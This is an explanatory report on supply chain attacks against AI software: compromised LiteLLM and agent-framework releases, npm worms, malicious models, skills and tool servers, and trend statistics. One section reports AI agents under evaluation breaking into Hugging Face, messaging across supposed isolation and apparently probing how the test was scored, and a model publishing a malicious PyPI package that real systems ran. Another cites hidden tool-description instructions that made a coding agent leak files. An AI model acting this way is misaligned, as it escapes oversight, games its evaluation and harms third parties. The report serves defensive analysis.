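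According to Help Net Security, Wiz saw someone testing stolen AWS keys about four and a half hours after the malware had sent them out, to see whether they gave access to the AI models that Amazon rents out. Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run models at somebody else's expense. In a few cases the attacker also listed the users and access keys in the victim's account, which might be preparation for going further. Wiz did not name the victims, but its observations are better evidence of harm than a count of downloads.

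Automated scanners flagged the October release almost immediately. The security company Aisle says it caught the package three minutes and 14 seconds after publication, according to Lupa.cz's *Zatímco se řešily chyby v PHP, útočníci propašovali malware*. But PyPI didn't quarantine the package until 104 minutes after publication, which was 77 minutes after Machluf's report. Once a scanner has flagged a package, someone still has to confirm the problem and remove the package. The release came out at about 4:40 a.m. in California, whose time zone LiteLLM used in its first announcement. The early hour may have slowed LiteLLM's response.

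### How many downloads, and how many machines?

A rough estimate of exposure starts from LiteLLM's normal traffic. Socket put its downloads from PyPI at about 23 million a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, and the malicious package was available for 104 of them:

23,000,000 ÷ 10,080 × 104 ≈ 237,000 downloads

This assumes that people download LiteLLM at a constant rate and that everyone gets the newest version. The second assumption is wrong, because many projects specify an older version and would have kept receiving it.

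Wiz reported about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. That is about a fifth of the estimate. The figure comes from ClickPy, a service that analyses PyPI's download records, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. It is the better figure to use because it counts the malicious version specifically.

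For the March compromise, CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* gives 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, slightly longer than the period LiteLLM reported. ITPro put normal traffic at more than 95 million downloads a month.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes used in the calculation | 46 | 104 |
| Estimate from normal traffic | About 100,000 | About 237,000 |
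| Reported downloads | 46,996 | About 49,000 |
| Reported downloads per minute | About 1,020 | About 470 |

The malicious versions were available for more than twice as long in October than in March, but were downloaded almost the same number of times. More projects may have pinned their version of LiteLLM after March. The time of day, the presence of two malicious versions in March or differences in how the two sources counted downloads could also partly explain the lower download rate in October.

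The number of compromised machines could be far below 49,000, because each download does not necessarily represent a separate victim. Release pipelines often start from an empty environment and download every package again for each build. If one company's pipeline ran every ten minutes, it would account for about ten downloads during the October attack. Security companies also download new packages to inspect them, and public mirrors copy them automatically.

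Download counts can also understate the number of installations, because a company may download a package once, store it on an internal server, and install it from there on hundreds of machines. The March attack could also reach people through transitive dependencies. CryptoSlate reports that 2,337 packages on PyPI depended on LiteLLM and that 88% of them, or about 2,060, had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions.

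Container images need a separate count because they already contain LiteLLM and are downloaded from Docker Hub or GitHub's container registry, so PyPI's records don't include them. The October images were available for 154 minutes on Docker Hub and 125 minutes on GitHub's registry. Four tags pointed to the corrupted image on Docker Hub, including "latest", which many systems request when they don't specify a version.

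These images may matter out of proportion to their number, because people use them to run the gateway itself, which stores provider keys. An accurate count would require both registries' download records for those tags during the attack. Even then, adding the result to PyPI's figure would count some companies twice.

### The differences between the two attacks

In March the attackers used a stolen token to bypass LiteLLM's release process. In October they took control of that process and used it to publish the malware, so that release had LiteLLM's usual signs of authenticity.

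The retailer's exposure would have depended on how it installed LiteLLM. If it ran the official container image, it would have been safe in March, but in October it would have received the malware if its server restarted during the attack and requested the "latest" tag. A retailer that had pinned LiteLLM to a specific version would have been safe both times unless it upgraded during one of the attacks.

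The October attacker was also more patient, obtaining an owner's token on 10 October and waiting eleven days before publishing anything. LiteLLM's relaxed approval rule took effect in the last few days of that wait. The attacker may have been watching for such a change, but the timing could equally be a coincidence.

No published evidence links the October attacker to TeamPCP, and the attacker didn't need anything stolen in March, because the master key leaked two months later. Both attacks followed a known leak that a company hadn't fully dealt with. Aqua replaced a credential but left the old one partly usable, and LiteLLM identified its exposed master key but didn't revoke it for more than four months.

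### What outsiders could check

Some parts of these accounts don't depend on trusting any one company. Several security companies separately analysed the malicious packages and described the same startup files and kinds of theft. PyPI and the container registries keep their own records of when files appeared. Small disagreements, such as whether PyPI acted at 13:20 or 13:23, don't change the overall account. Socket also found the lookalike repository's name in the October image's build records, which supports LiteLLM's explanation of how its pipeline came to publish the malware.

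The events inside LiteLLM are harder to confirm. Outsiders could see that the company had published a settings file containing a key, but they have to rely on its account of how the attacker used that key on 10 October and when LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule. The attacker deleted some of the relevant records. LiteLLM's account is fairly credible because much of it is embarrassing to the company. Its assurance that customers of its paid edition were unaffected deserves more caution, because the company has a commercial reason to say so.

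Other claims depend on trusting security vendors. Hudson Rock's list of domains depends on its reading of a stolen archive, and Wiz's report that stolen keys were used depends on data from systems it monitors. Aisle has an obvious interest in advertising a detection time of three minutes. These companies may well be right, and they often have evidence that nobody else can see, but that also makes their claims difficult to verify.

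LiteLLM's explanation of the March attack is less settled than its explanation of the October one. Within days of the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff presented its cause as their "present understanding". LiteLLM had hired investigators from Google's Mandiant to confirm the source. The company's first explanation of the October attack lasted only two days.

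## Other attacks on AI packages, models and registries

Attackers had used other AI projects to reach their users before LiteLLM. In December 2022 someone put a malicious package called torchtriton on PyPI. PyTorch kept a genuine package of that name on its own server for its nightly builds (unfinished daily versions), but the installer downloaded the PyPI copy instead. For about five days, Linux users who installed a nightly build with that installer got code that copied their login keys and other files. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code when opened, though some looked like researchers' experiments. In December 2024 attackers got into the release pipeline of Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, and published versions that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. More malicious versions were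 published a few days later.

### Kits for building agents

On 17 November 2026 an attacker used Microsoft's own publisher account on PyPI to release two malicious versions of agent-framework, the company's open-source toolkit for building agents. PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The quarantine evidently left the attacker able to publish, because they uploaded 1.26.2 two minutes later. PyPI removed that version after about eight minutes.

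Help Net Security reported that both versions also installed the framework's genuine core, so developers' agents kept working while the malware searched for credentials. The malware also requested new access tokens from cloud services, but StepSecurity, one of the companies that analysed it, had no confirmation that any service issued one.

The package normally has 192,534 downloads a month, which is a poor guide to the number of victims. TechRadar started from a normal rate of 287 an hour and estimated about 150 downloads of the malicious versions. That figure fits the 31 minutes of version 1.26.1 alone. For both versions the same method gives:

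287 × (31 + 8) ÷ 60 ≈ 187 downloads

As with LiteLLM, the true number is probably lower because of pinned versions. A lockfile that named the clean version 1.26.0 would have kept the installer on that version, although IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* claims that lockfiles would not have helped.

Nobody has explained how the attacker got permission to publish. Researchers suspected a compromised account, according to Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves* (2026), and Microsoft said it had made some repositories private while it reviewed them. The Finnish electronics magazine ETN reported that Microsoft still couldn't say at the end of November when it would reopen the framework's source code.

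Microsoft had lost control of another Python package six months earlier. Durable Task manages long jobs on Microsoft's cloud and isn't specifically an AI tool, but the malware in it collected the settings of AI coding programs along with cloud credentials. *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (Kurmi, 2026) lists three malicious versions, uploaded on 19 May at 16:19, 16:49 and 16:54 UTC. Amazon's security service published a warning at 16:47, before the other two were uploaded. Microsoft confirmed that it had withdrawn them all at 18:04, 105 minutes after the first upload.

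Microsoft's release pipeline did not run that day, so the attacker must have uploaded the files directly, with a stolen token or through a maintainer's account. The package had more than 400,000 downloads a month, but Kurmi does not say how many times the malicious versions were downloaded. On computers with Israeli or Iranian settings, the malware had a one-in-six chance of trying to erase every file. Kurmi attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, because the malware used an internet address from the group's earlier campaigns.

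On 5 June someone added malicious files to another Durable Task repository on GitHub. This time a developer didn't have to install a package, because the malware could run when they opened the project folder in the editor VS Code or one of three AI coding tools (Kurmi, 2026, *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*). The change carried the name of the contributor whose account the attacker had used in May. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* suggests that Microsoft never replaced the stolen credentials. Kurmi considers that possible, but the contributor may also have been infected again, or the attacker may have forged the name.

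GitHub responded by disabling 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. TechRadar describes all 73 as compromised, whereas Kurmi documents a malicious change in only one. One of the disabled repositories held an add-on that companies use to deploy programs to Microsoft's cloud. Disabling it stopped release pipelines whether or not the malware had reached them, and more than 20 developers reported such failures.

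Tensorlake sells isolated environments in which companies can run AI agents safely. To use the service, developers install an npm package on their own machines, where the credentials are. The attack of 8 October 2026 corrupted that package without breaking the environments' isolation. Somebody had pushed the malicious files to Tensorlake's repository under a maintainer's name at 01:20 UTC on 7 October, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). The company's own release pipeline then published them.

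Researchers detected the release about eleven minutes after publication. Mishcon de Reya puts normal traffic at about 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 in eleven minutes. More people may have downloaded the release before npm removed it. The files had already been in the repository for about a day. How the attacker came to act under the maintainer's name remains unexplained.

The Tensorlake malware also made recovery harder. It kept checking whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and if the victim revoked the token, it could run code designed to wipe the victim's personal files. Mishcon de Reya therefore advises victims to remove the malware before revoking any credentials, although revoking them is usually the first step after a theft.

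Investigators did establish how the attacker compromised pantheon-agents, a smaller package. An advisory reproduced by the security company Averlon attributes the compromise to a stolen, long-lived PyPI token. The attacker used it to upload two malicious versions directly to PyPI, and the project's source code on GitHub contained no malicious code.

### How a worm moves between packages

A worm is malware that spreads by itself. Shai-Hulud, which first appeared in September 2025, does this with maintainers' publishing rights. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes the basic cycle:

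1. A maintainer installs an infected package, and the worm finds the token the maintainer uses to publish on npm.
2. The worm looks up every package that the token can publish.
3. It adds itself to those packages and publishes new versions.
4. Other maintainers install the new versions, and the cycle repeats with their tokens.

A worm that infects a maintainer with twenty packages can therefore publish twenty infected releases within minutes. Most people who install them publish no packages, so the worm can't spread through them, though it may still steal their credentials. The outbreak grows only while each infected maintainer passes the worm to more than one other maintainer, on average, before the registry removes the releases.

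The wave of 11 May 2026 started when the attacker proposed a change to TanStack, a set of tools for building websites that has no particular connection with AI. TanStack's automated system ran the proposed code, which planted files in a cache that later runs reuse. Eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, legitimate change, which started the release pipeline. The pipeline loaded the planted files, and code in those files read the pipeline's short-lived identity token from memory and exchanged it for permission to publish on npm. The attacker therefore did not need a stolen npm token.

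The malicious versions had valid provenance, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). The project's own pipeline had published them, as with LiteLLM's October release.

Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42 counted 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, and 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages by the end of the day. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) reported that the affected packages included the official JavaScript kit of the French AI laboratory Mistral AI. The worm also reached packages from Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking models' answers. TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the attack. The worm's source code became public the next day, and Unit 42 has already seen copycats, so similar code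 is now weaker evidence of who is responsible.

In August another wave, called ChainDrop, reached at least 384 packages. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* found that after the first packages, it spread mostly through stolen npm tokens. The 500 million in the title is the usual number of weekly downloads for the packages hit first, and one program can account for several of those downloads. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) links the October attack on Tensorlake to the same campaign.

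OpenAI and Grafana Labs have both described how the May wave affected them. The attackers got into OpenAI's internal engineering systems, and the company replaced the certificates that prove its applications are genuine, so Mac users had to update ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* points out that OpenAI had an interest in presenting the breach as narrow. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the attack was limited to the company's GitHub environment. Grafana hired Mandiant for an independent audit.

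In the same month, a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for VS Code, was available for only about 18 minutes but, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, led to the theft of roughly 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. The estimate of 187 downloads for agent-framework is therefore only mildly reassuring, because the damage depends on whose machines downloaded the package.

Attackers also compromised software for training and running models. Delimiter's *PyPI Package Hack Steals Credentials in Supply Chain Attack* dates two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a popular training library, to 30 April 2026. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) links them to the same family of worms. Three malicious versions of xinference, a program for running models, contained the comment "hacked by teampcp", according to a summary on daily.dev. Anyone could have written that comment,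 so on its own it is weak evidence of who was responsible.

### Malicious models, tool servers and skills

Most of the known malicious models of 2025 used the model file to carry ordinary malware. In February the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files gave an outsider control of the machine that opened them. The files were broken partway through, and Python ran the malicious instructions before it reached the fault, but Hugging Face's scanner did not flag the files. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial than a working attack, and no victim is known.

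In May 2025 the same company found three packages on PyPI that posed as kits for Alibaba's AI services and had a password stealer hidden inside a model file. The attackers relied on a convincing name and did not need anyone's credentials. PyPI removed the packages in less than a day, after about 1,600 downloads.

A tool server is a program that lets an AI model use an outside service, such as email. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package containing a tool server for the email service Postmark, was secretly copying every message to the package's developer. Postmark was not involved with the package. The developer had published fifteen harmless versions before adding the line that copied the emails, about a week before Koi's report. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, but the number of messages the developer received is not publicly known.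 If the furniture retailer's assistant had sent its refund confirmations through this package, the developer would have received a copy of each one.

Skills are folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task. In early 2026, Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and judged 341 malicious, about 12%. Nearly all of the malicious skills contained instructions telling users to install another program first, usually a password stealer. These were real attacks, but tricking users into installing malware is an old technique, and the number of malicious skills doesn't show how many people fell for it.

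Researchers have demonstrated attacks that are more specific to AI. In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered an open model to give a false answer about the first moon landing but otherwise behave normally, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a misspelling of the name of the lab that made the original. In 2025 Invariant Labs hid instructions in a tool's description, and a coding agent that read the description leaked private files. Both demonstrations used real products, but neither shows that criminals have carried out such attacks.

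### When the attacker is an AI agent

In two incidents in 2026, the intruder was an AI model being tested. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities of AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. A registry such as Hugging Face is also a supplier, so an intruder who could replace its files might reach the users of many models at once. A user who had saved a model's hash before the break-in could at least check that the file was still the same.

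In the other incident, an Anthropic model published a malicious package on PyPI during a security evaluation, and 15 real systems ran it within an hour, according to *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the model was Mythos 5 and that the evaluation had been misconfigured. Anyone with an account can publish on PyPI, so the model needed no stolen credential.

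One of the 15 systems was a security company's malware scanner. Some scanners run unfamiliar packages to see what they do, so a new package can run on real machines before any customer has chosen it. This also complicates counts of victims, because malware run in a scanner can do harm only if the scanner is badly isolated.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the better-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, apart from LiteLLM.

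| Case | Way in | Time exposed | Known reach | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models on Hugging Face, February 2025 | Uploaded by their makers | Unclear | No known victims | Whether they were attacks or trials |
| Fake Alibaba kits, May 2025 | Uploaded under misleading names | Less than a day | About 1,600 downloads | Number of victims |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Developer turned a working tool malicious | About a week | About 1,500 downloads a week | Number of emails copied |
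| ClawHub skills, early 2026 | Uploaded by attackers | Unclear | 341 skills | Number of victims |
| TanStack, Mistral AI and others, May 2026 | TanStack's release pipeline, then the worm | Varied | 169 npm packages in a day; breaches at OpenAI and Grafana Labs | Total number of victims |
| Durable Task package, May 2026 | Direct upload with a stolen token or account | Up to 105 minutes | Over 400,000 downloads in a normal month | Downloads of the malicious versions |
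| Durable Task repository, June 2026 | Apparently the same contributor's account | Hours | One documented malicious change; 73 repositories disabled | Whether the old credentials still worked |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI agents under test | Three days | About 700 agents took part | The agents' motive, beyond METR's likely explanation |
| Anthropic's test package, disclosed July 2026 | Published by the model | Unclear | 15 systems | Lasting harm, if any |
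| Tensorlake, October 2026 | Malicious files under a maintainer's name | At least 11 minutes | About 12,000 downloads in a normal week | How the attacker got access |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | Microsoft's publisher account | 31 and 8 minutes | Perhaps 187 downloads | How the attacker got access |

Confirmed harm has come far more often from malicious packages and stolen credentials than from altered model behaviour. OpenAI and Grafana Labs acknowledged breaches that began with a package. After the second attack on LiteLLM, in October, Wiz saw someone testing stolen cloud keys. None of the real attacks in the table harmed anyone through changed weights. The closest case is postmark-mcp, which changed a tool's behaviour but not the model.

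Part of this difference must come from what people can notice. A password stealer has to send the stolen passwords somewhere, and several companies are paid to check new releases for such code. No comparable industry tests every new model for hidden behaviour. A retailer whose AI assistant approved a few odd refunds would probably blame an ordinary mistake.

A rough calculation shows how little the absence of known cases proves. Suppose deployers recognise only 1% of the backdoored models that reach them. If there had been 50 such models, the chance that nobody recognised any of them would be:

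0.99^50 ≈ 61%

It would take about 300 backdoored models to bring that chance down to 5%. If deployers instead recognised half of backdoored models, five would bring it down to about 3%. Nobody knows the real rate, but research on hidden backdoors suggests it's low.

Scanners also miss malicious packages. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that hid malware in a pickle file disguised as a settings file. The malware stayed locked unless the program had already loaded another common package, which is often true of a developer's program but not of a scanner testing the package alone. The campaign had been running since 25 September, about ten weeks before the article appeared.

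There are also reasons to think attackers do prefer credentials. A stolen cloud key is useful immediately, whoever owns it. To profit from a backdoored model, an attacker has to get a company to adopt it, find out where the company uses it, and send it the trigger. That is a lot of work for a criminal who can sell stolen passwords, though it may be worthwhile for a government or a fraudster with a specific target.

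## Whether attacks on AI components are increasing

Most of the known compromises of AI packages date from 2026. This could be because attacks have increased or because more people are watching for them. People who say attacks are increasing may mean that registries receive more malicious packages of every kind, that attackers target AI components more often, or that AI components account for a growing share of attacks or of the harm. There is plenty of data on malicious packages in general but very little on AI components.

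### What counts as an attack

In a 2021 study, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found 24 supply chain attacks between January 2020 and early July 2021. It counted only cases in which the attacker had compromised a supplier and then used that to attack the supplier's customers. Sonatype, an American company that sells tools for managing open-source software, counts malicious packages, including any that nobody ever installed, which ENISA's definition would exclude. It had logged more than 1.8 million by mid-2026.

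Databases of AI incidents use other definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, includes events in which an AI system is implicated in actual or near harm. A password stealer hidden in an AI package might not qualify, because the AI system itself didn't cause the harm. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in that database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023, but a deepfake and a poisoned model would each count as one incident. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, mixes real attacks with researchers' demonstrations and isn't meant to record every case.

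Trends are also harder to measure because attacks may be disclosed in a later quarter than the one in which they happened. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes an OWASP roundup of incidents disclosed in the third quarter of 2026, but one of its three main cases is a pair of worm outbreaks from May and June.

### Malicious packages of every kind

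*Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (Niloy, 2026) cites Sonatype's total of over 1.2 million malicious packages alongside a statement that open-source software faces "escalating threats". That total is cumulative, so unless it is corrected, it would not fall even if attacks stopped. It therefore doesn't show on its own whether attacks are increasing.

Subtracting each total from the next gives the number added in each period, which is more useful. The first two totals below come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Sonatype Reports 156% Increase in OSS Malicious Packages*, and the rest from Sonatype's own publications.

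| Date | Total logged | Added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 191,255 | – |
| Autumn 2024 | 704,102 | 512,847 |
| December 2024 | 778,529 | 74,427 |
| June 2025 | 845,204 | 66,675 |
| September 2025 | 877,522 | 32,318 |
| December 2025 | 1,233,219 | 355,697 |
| March 2026 | 1,346,867 | 113,648 |
| June 2026 | Over 1.8 million | Over 453,000 |

Sonatype added about 513,000 malicious packages to its count in the year to autumn 2024 and about 455,000 in 2025, a fall of 11%. Yet the headline of its January 2026 announcement was that malware had grown by 75% (Sonatype, 2026). That is how much the cumulative total grew between the company's two annual reports, from 704,102 to the 1,233,219 given in *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026).

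Sonatype's *Malware Targeting Developers Reaches 845K Packages* (2025) reported that the total volume the company had logged was 188% higher than a year earlier. SiliconANGLE's news article *Sonatype report finds 188% spike in open-source malware in the second quarter* (2025) made a similar mistake by presenting this as a jump during the quarter, when Sonatype had logged only 16,279 new packages in that quarter.

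Sonatype added over 566,000 packages to its count in the first half of 2026, which looks like a real increase, but its figures are too inconsistent to say precisely how large the increase was. Sonatype (2026) announced 21,764 new packages for the first quarter, while its total rose by 113,648. It had moved the start of its count from 2019 to 2017, which may explain part of the difference. An older mismatch is stranger, because BetaNews' *One in eight open source downloads have known and avoidable risks* (2023) reports that Sonatype logged 245,032 malicious packages in 2023, but Sonatype's later figures leave only 191,255 for the whole period before November of that year.

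### Spam, and the packages that steal something

Much of the flood of new packages isn't an attack on the people who install them. In late 2025, a campaign called IndonesianFoods published a new npm package every seven seconds. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* counts 169,538 packages in the campaign, over a third of the year's additions. Some of these packages exploited tea, a scheme that rewards open-source developers with cryptocurrency tokens, and most seemed designed to overwhelm the registry.

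Sonatype classed 55.9% of the packages it counted in 2025 as abuse of the registry, a category that includes collecting such tokens and advertising spam links. Another 27.5% were merely unwanted, for example because they were empty. The remaining sixth, roughly, included packages that steal secrets such as passwords and keys, which made up only 3.9% of the total, or around 17,700.

The number of new secret-stealing packages has been steadier than the total. New malicious packages of all kinds fell by 94% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, from the 394,877 reported in Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* to 21,764. About 4,200 packages in that first quarter stole secrets, close to the 2025 average of 4,400 a quarter. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* reports 4,117 in the second quarter on PyPI and NuGet (a registry for Microsoft's .NET software),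 not counting npm. So the theft of secrets probably did increase in mid-2026, though far less than the total.

Other counts differ from Sonatype's, even in direction. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 malicious packages that year. That is about a forty-fifth of Sonatype's number, and it rose by 73% in a year when Sonatype's additions fell. In 2024, Sonatype announced a 156% increase, while ReversingLabs saw simple lookalike packages drop by more than 70%, according to ISACA's *The 2025 Software Supply Chain Security Report*. If ReversingLabs measured the same thing in both years, for every 100 packages in 2023 there were about 30 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, so the 73% rise would still leave the total at about half its 2023 level.

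The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs a public database that aims to be a comprehensive collection of reports on malicious packages, and it has stated there that such attacks happen more often each year. But the database's size depends heavily on who sends reports, and vendors such as Amazon are among the contributors. By May 2026, Amazon's security researchers, who publish their findings to the database, had identified 188,538 packages on npm and 12 on PyPI, according to AWS's *Security research*. AWS has also described a token-farming campaign of more than 150,000 packages that the same team found. That campaign may therefore account for about four fifths of Amazon's contributions.

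Counts also rise when researchers search more thoroughly or in more places. If attackers publish 1,000 malicious packages every year and researchers go from finding 10% of them to finding 30%, the count triples. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that GitHub now imports OpenSSF's reports for registries other than npm, so part of the increase in malware recorded in GitHub's database comes from that import.

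Open source itself is growing. Sonatype estimated 6.6 trillion downloads in 2024 and 9.8 trillion in 2025 across four large registries. Dividing its additions by these gives a rough rate:

Year to autumn 2024: 512,847 ÷ 6,600 billion ≈ 78 malicious packages per billion downloads

2025: 454,690 ÷ 9,800 billion ≈ 46 malicious packages per billion downloads

Download counts are a poor basis for measuring risk because, as Sonatype acknowledges, automated systems download the same packages repeatedly. The number of packages published each year would be a better basis for comparison. Still, growth in malware doesn't show whether risk is increasing unless it is compared with growth in the registries.

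Most of the companies behind these figures sell protection against malicious packages. Sonatype's quarterly announcements also report how many attacks its Repository Firewall product blocked. The counts may still be accurate, but selling this protection gives the company a reason to prefer a total that always goes up. The number of blocked attacks may be more informative than the total, since it reflects packages that somebody tried to install. It rose by 13%, from 120,612 in the last quarter of 2025 to 136,107 in the first quarter of 2026, while the number of new malicious packages fell sharply. An increase in customers could also explain the rise.

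### Two counts of malicious models

JFrog reports 495 malicious models. The Adelaide researchers who traced flagged models through public code took a list of 16,977 from Protect AI's database. With roughly 2.5 million public models on Hugging Face, the shares are:

495 ÷ 2,500,000 ≈ 0.02%

16,977 ÷ 2,500,000 ≈ 0.7%

Protect AI's count is 34 times JFrog's, so someone who used JFrog's count for one year and Protect AI's for the next would see a 34-fold increase even if nobody had uploaded a new model.

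Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. JFrog counts models it considers malicious, whereas Protect AI flags any file that could do something dangerous. JFrog claimed in 2025 that its analysis of the code inside a model removed more than 96% of the false alarms raised by other scanners on the site. If nearly all the 16,977 flags were false alarms, removing 96% would leave about 680, which is fairly close to 495. But JFrog was advertising a product, and the lists may cover different periods, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

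Counts also depend on which file formats a scanner supports and whether its owner includes deleted models or old versions. Even figures from one company may not be comparable. In April 2025 Protect AI reported "unsafe" or "suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, three times as many as the Adelaide team's list contained nine months later. This difference does not establish that Hugging Face became three times safer, because the earlier figure included models that were merely suspicious, which the later list may have left out.

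Measuring the trend properly would require running the same version of one scanner on a random sample of each year's uploads. The samples would have to come from copies made at the time of upload, because registries delete some dangerous models and earlier years would otherwise look safer than they were. The samples would also have to be large. If 0.02% of uploaded models were malicious, a sample of 10,000 would include about two, too few to distinguish a doubling from chance. With 100,000 models a year, a rise from 20 malicious models to 40 would be fairly convincing.

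JFrog says malicious models on Hugging Face increased 6.5-fold in 2024, which is the closest thing to a published trend. The total number of models on the site more than doubled that year, so by this count malicious models increased faster than models overall. But better scanning could have produced the same result. Sonatype thinks many of the malicious uploads it has seen on Hugging Face are researchers' demonstrations rather than attacks, some of them openly labelled as unsafe.

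### AI's share of malicious packages

Sonatype's report for the second quarter of 2026 allows an estimate of how many malicious models it logged. npm accounted for 96.6% of the quarter's packages, and Hugging Face models for 6.8% of the remainder:

0.034 × 0.068 ≈ 0.23%

That is about 1,000 models in three months, twice JFrog's whole count, out of roughly 453,000 additions. AI's share of malicious packages is tiny, but npm spam makes up so much of the total that a change in the share would mostly reflect the amount of spam. If the IndonesianFoods spam returned, AI's share would drop even if attackers were just as interested in AI as before.

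PyPI may be a better place to look, since most AI software is written in Python. ReversingLabs counted 1,575 malicious packages there in 2024 and 891 in 2025. Sonatype counted about 3,900 in the first quarter of 2026 and about 7,500 in the second, though 3,286 of those in the second quarter were unwanted rather than malicious. OpenSourceMalware's *The software supply chain malware landscape*, based on a separate database of more than 166,000 threats, found that npm and PyPI malware grew at similar rates between January and mid-May 2026. It also recorded more account takeovers, which tend to be more dangerous than spam because they reach people who already use a package.

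Malware on PyPI probably increased in 2026 after a quieter 2025. *eDySec* (Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 500 malware reports to PyPI each month, but several people can report the same package. None of these sources separates AI packages from the rest of PyPI.

Documented cases give a rough indication of the trend. Attackers reached users of PyTorch's nightly builds in 2022 and corrupted Ultralytics in 2024. In 2026 they got malicious code into releases of at least seven AI projects: LiteLLM, PyTorch Lightning, xinference, Mistral AI's software kit, Guardrails AI, Microsoft's agent-framework and Tensorlake. Better detection probably doesn't explain all of the increase, because the compromise of a well-known package is hard to overlook. But the seven cases are not independent. One wave of a worm hit both Mistral AI and Guardrails AI, and researchers have linked at least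 two of the others to the same family of malware.

### Whether the harm is growing

Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a yearly analysis of data breaches. In the 2025 edition, third parties played a part in 30% of breaches, up from 15% the year before. This is the best-known evidence that supply chain problems are doing more damage, but Verizon's category is broad. It includes break-ins at a company's service providers and attacks through accidental flaws in a vendor's software, so a breach can count even if nobody corrupted a component. Verizon gives no comparable figure for AI components.

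ENISA's general incident figures are even less suited to the question. The agency analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, and 77% of them were attempts to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. A rise or fall in that total would be weak evidence of whether corrupted packages are becoming more or less common.

Mehedi and colleagues cite an estimate from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, which put the worldwide cost of software supply chain attacks at $59 billion in 2025 and projected $138 billion by 2031, equivalent to steady growth of about 15% a year. The projection assumes this growth, so it isn't evidence of it, and the estimate covers all software, not just AI components.

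The evidence for AI components is a handful of incidents with known consequences, such as the theft of cloud keys through corrupted releases of LiteLLM. One such release may do more harm than 100,000 spam packages, but no published count gives it more weight.

### Amazon's finding about North Korea

Amazon's security team attributed the compromise of four npm packages to one group linked to North Korea, in an announcement that MeriTalk's *Amazon Links North Korea to Open Source Software Attacks* dates to 29 July 2026. The packages were typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk in September 2025, and axios in March 2026. Others had already blamed the group for compromising axios, which has more than 100 million downloads a week, but the connection to the other three was new.

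AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* attributes the attacks to the group with "medium confidence", based on reused code, similar methods and the servers that controlled the malware. In three of the cases, the attackers had tricked a maintainer into giving them access. Few people downloaded the corrupted typo-crypto package, and Amazon thinks the group used it for practice.

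One headline for *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) went further than Amazon, describing the group as being behind the surge in open-source attacks. Amazon says the volume and sophistication of attacks have increased since the XZ Utils case, and attributes this largely to both actors linked to North Korea and criminal groups. It gives no figures for the increase.

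North Korea can't be behind the surge in the number of packages. Sonatype linked just over 800 packages in 2025 to Lazarus, the best-known North Korean hacking group, which is less than 0.2% of the packages Sonatype added that year. The case for North Korea's role is much stronger when measured by reach. Amazon cites research by Wiz that the debug and chalk compromise affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. None of the four packages is an AI component, but a company's AI software may well depend on one of them.

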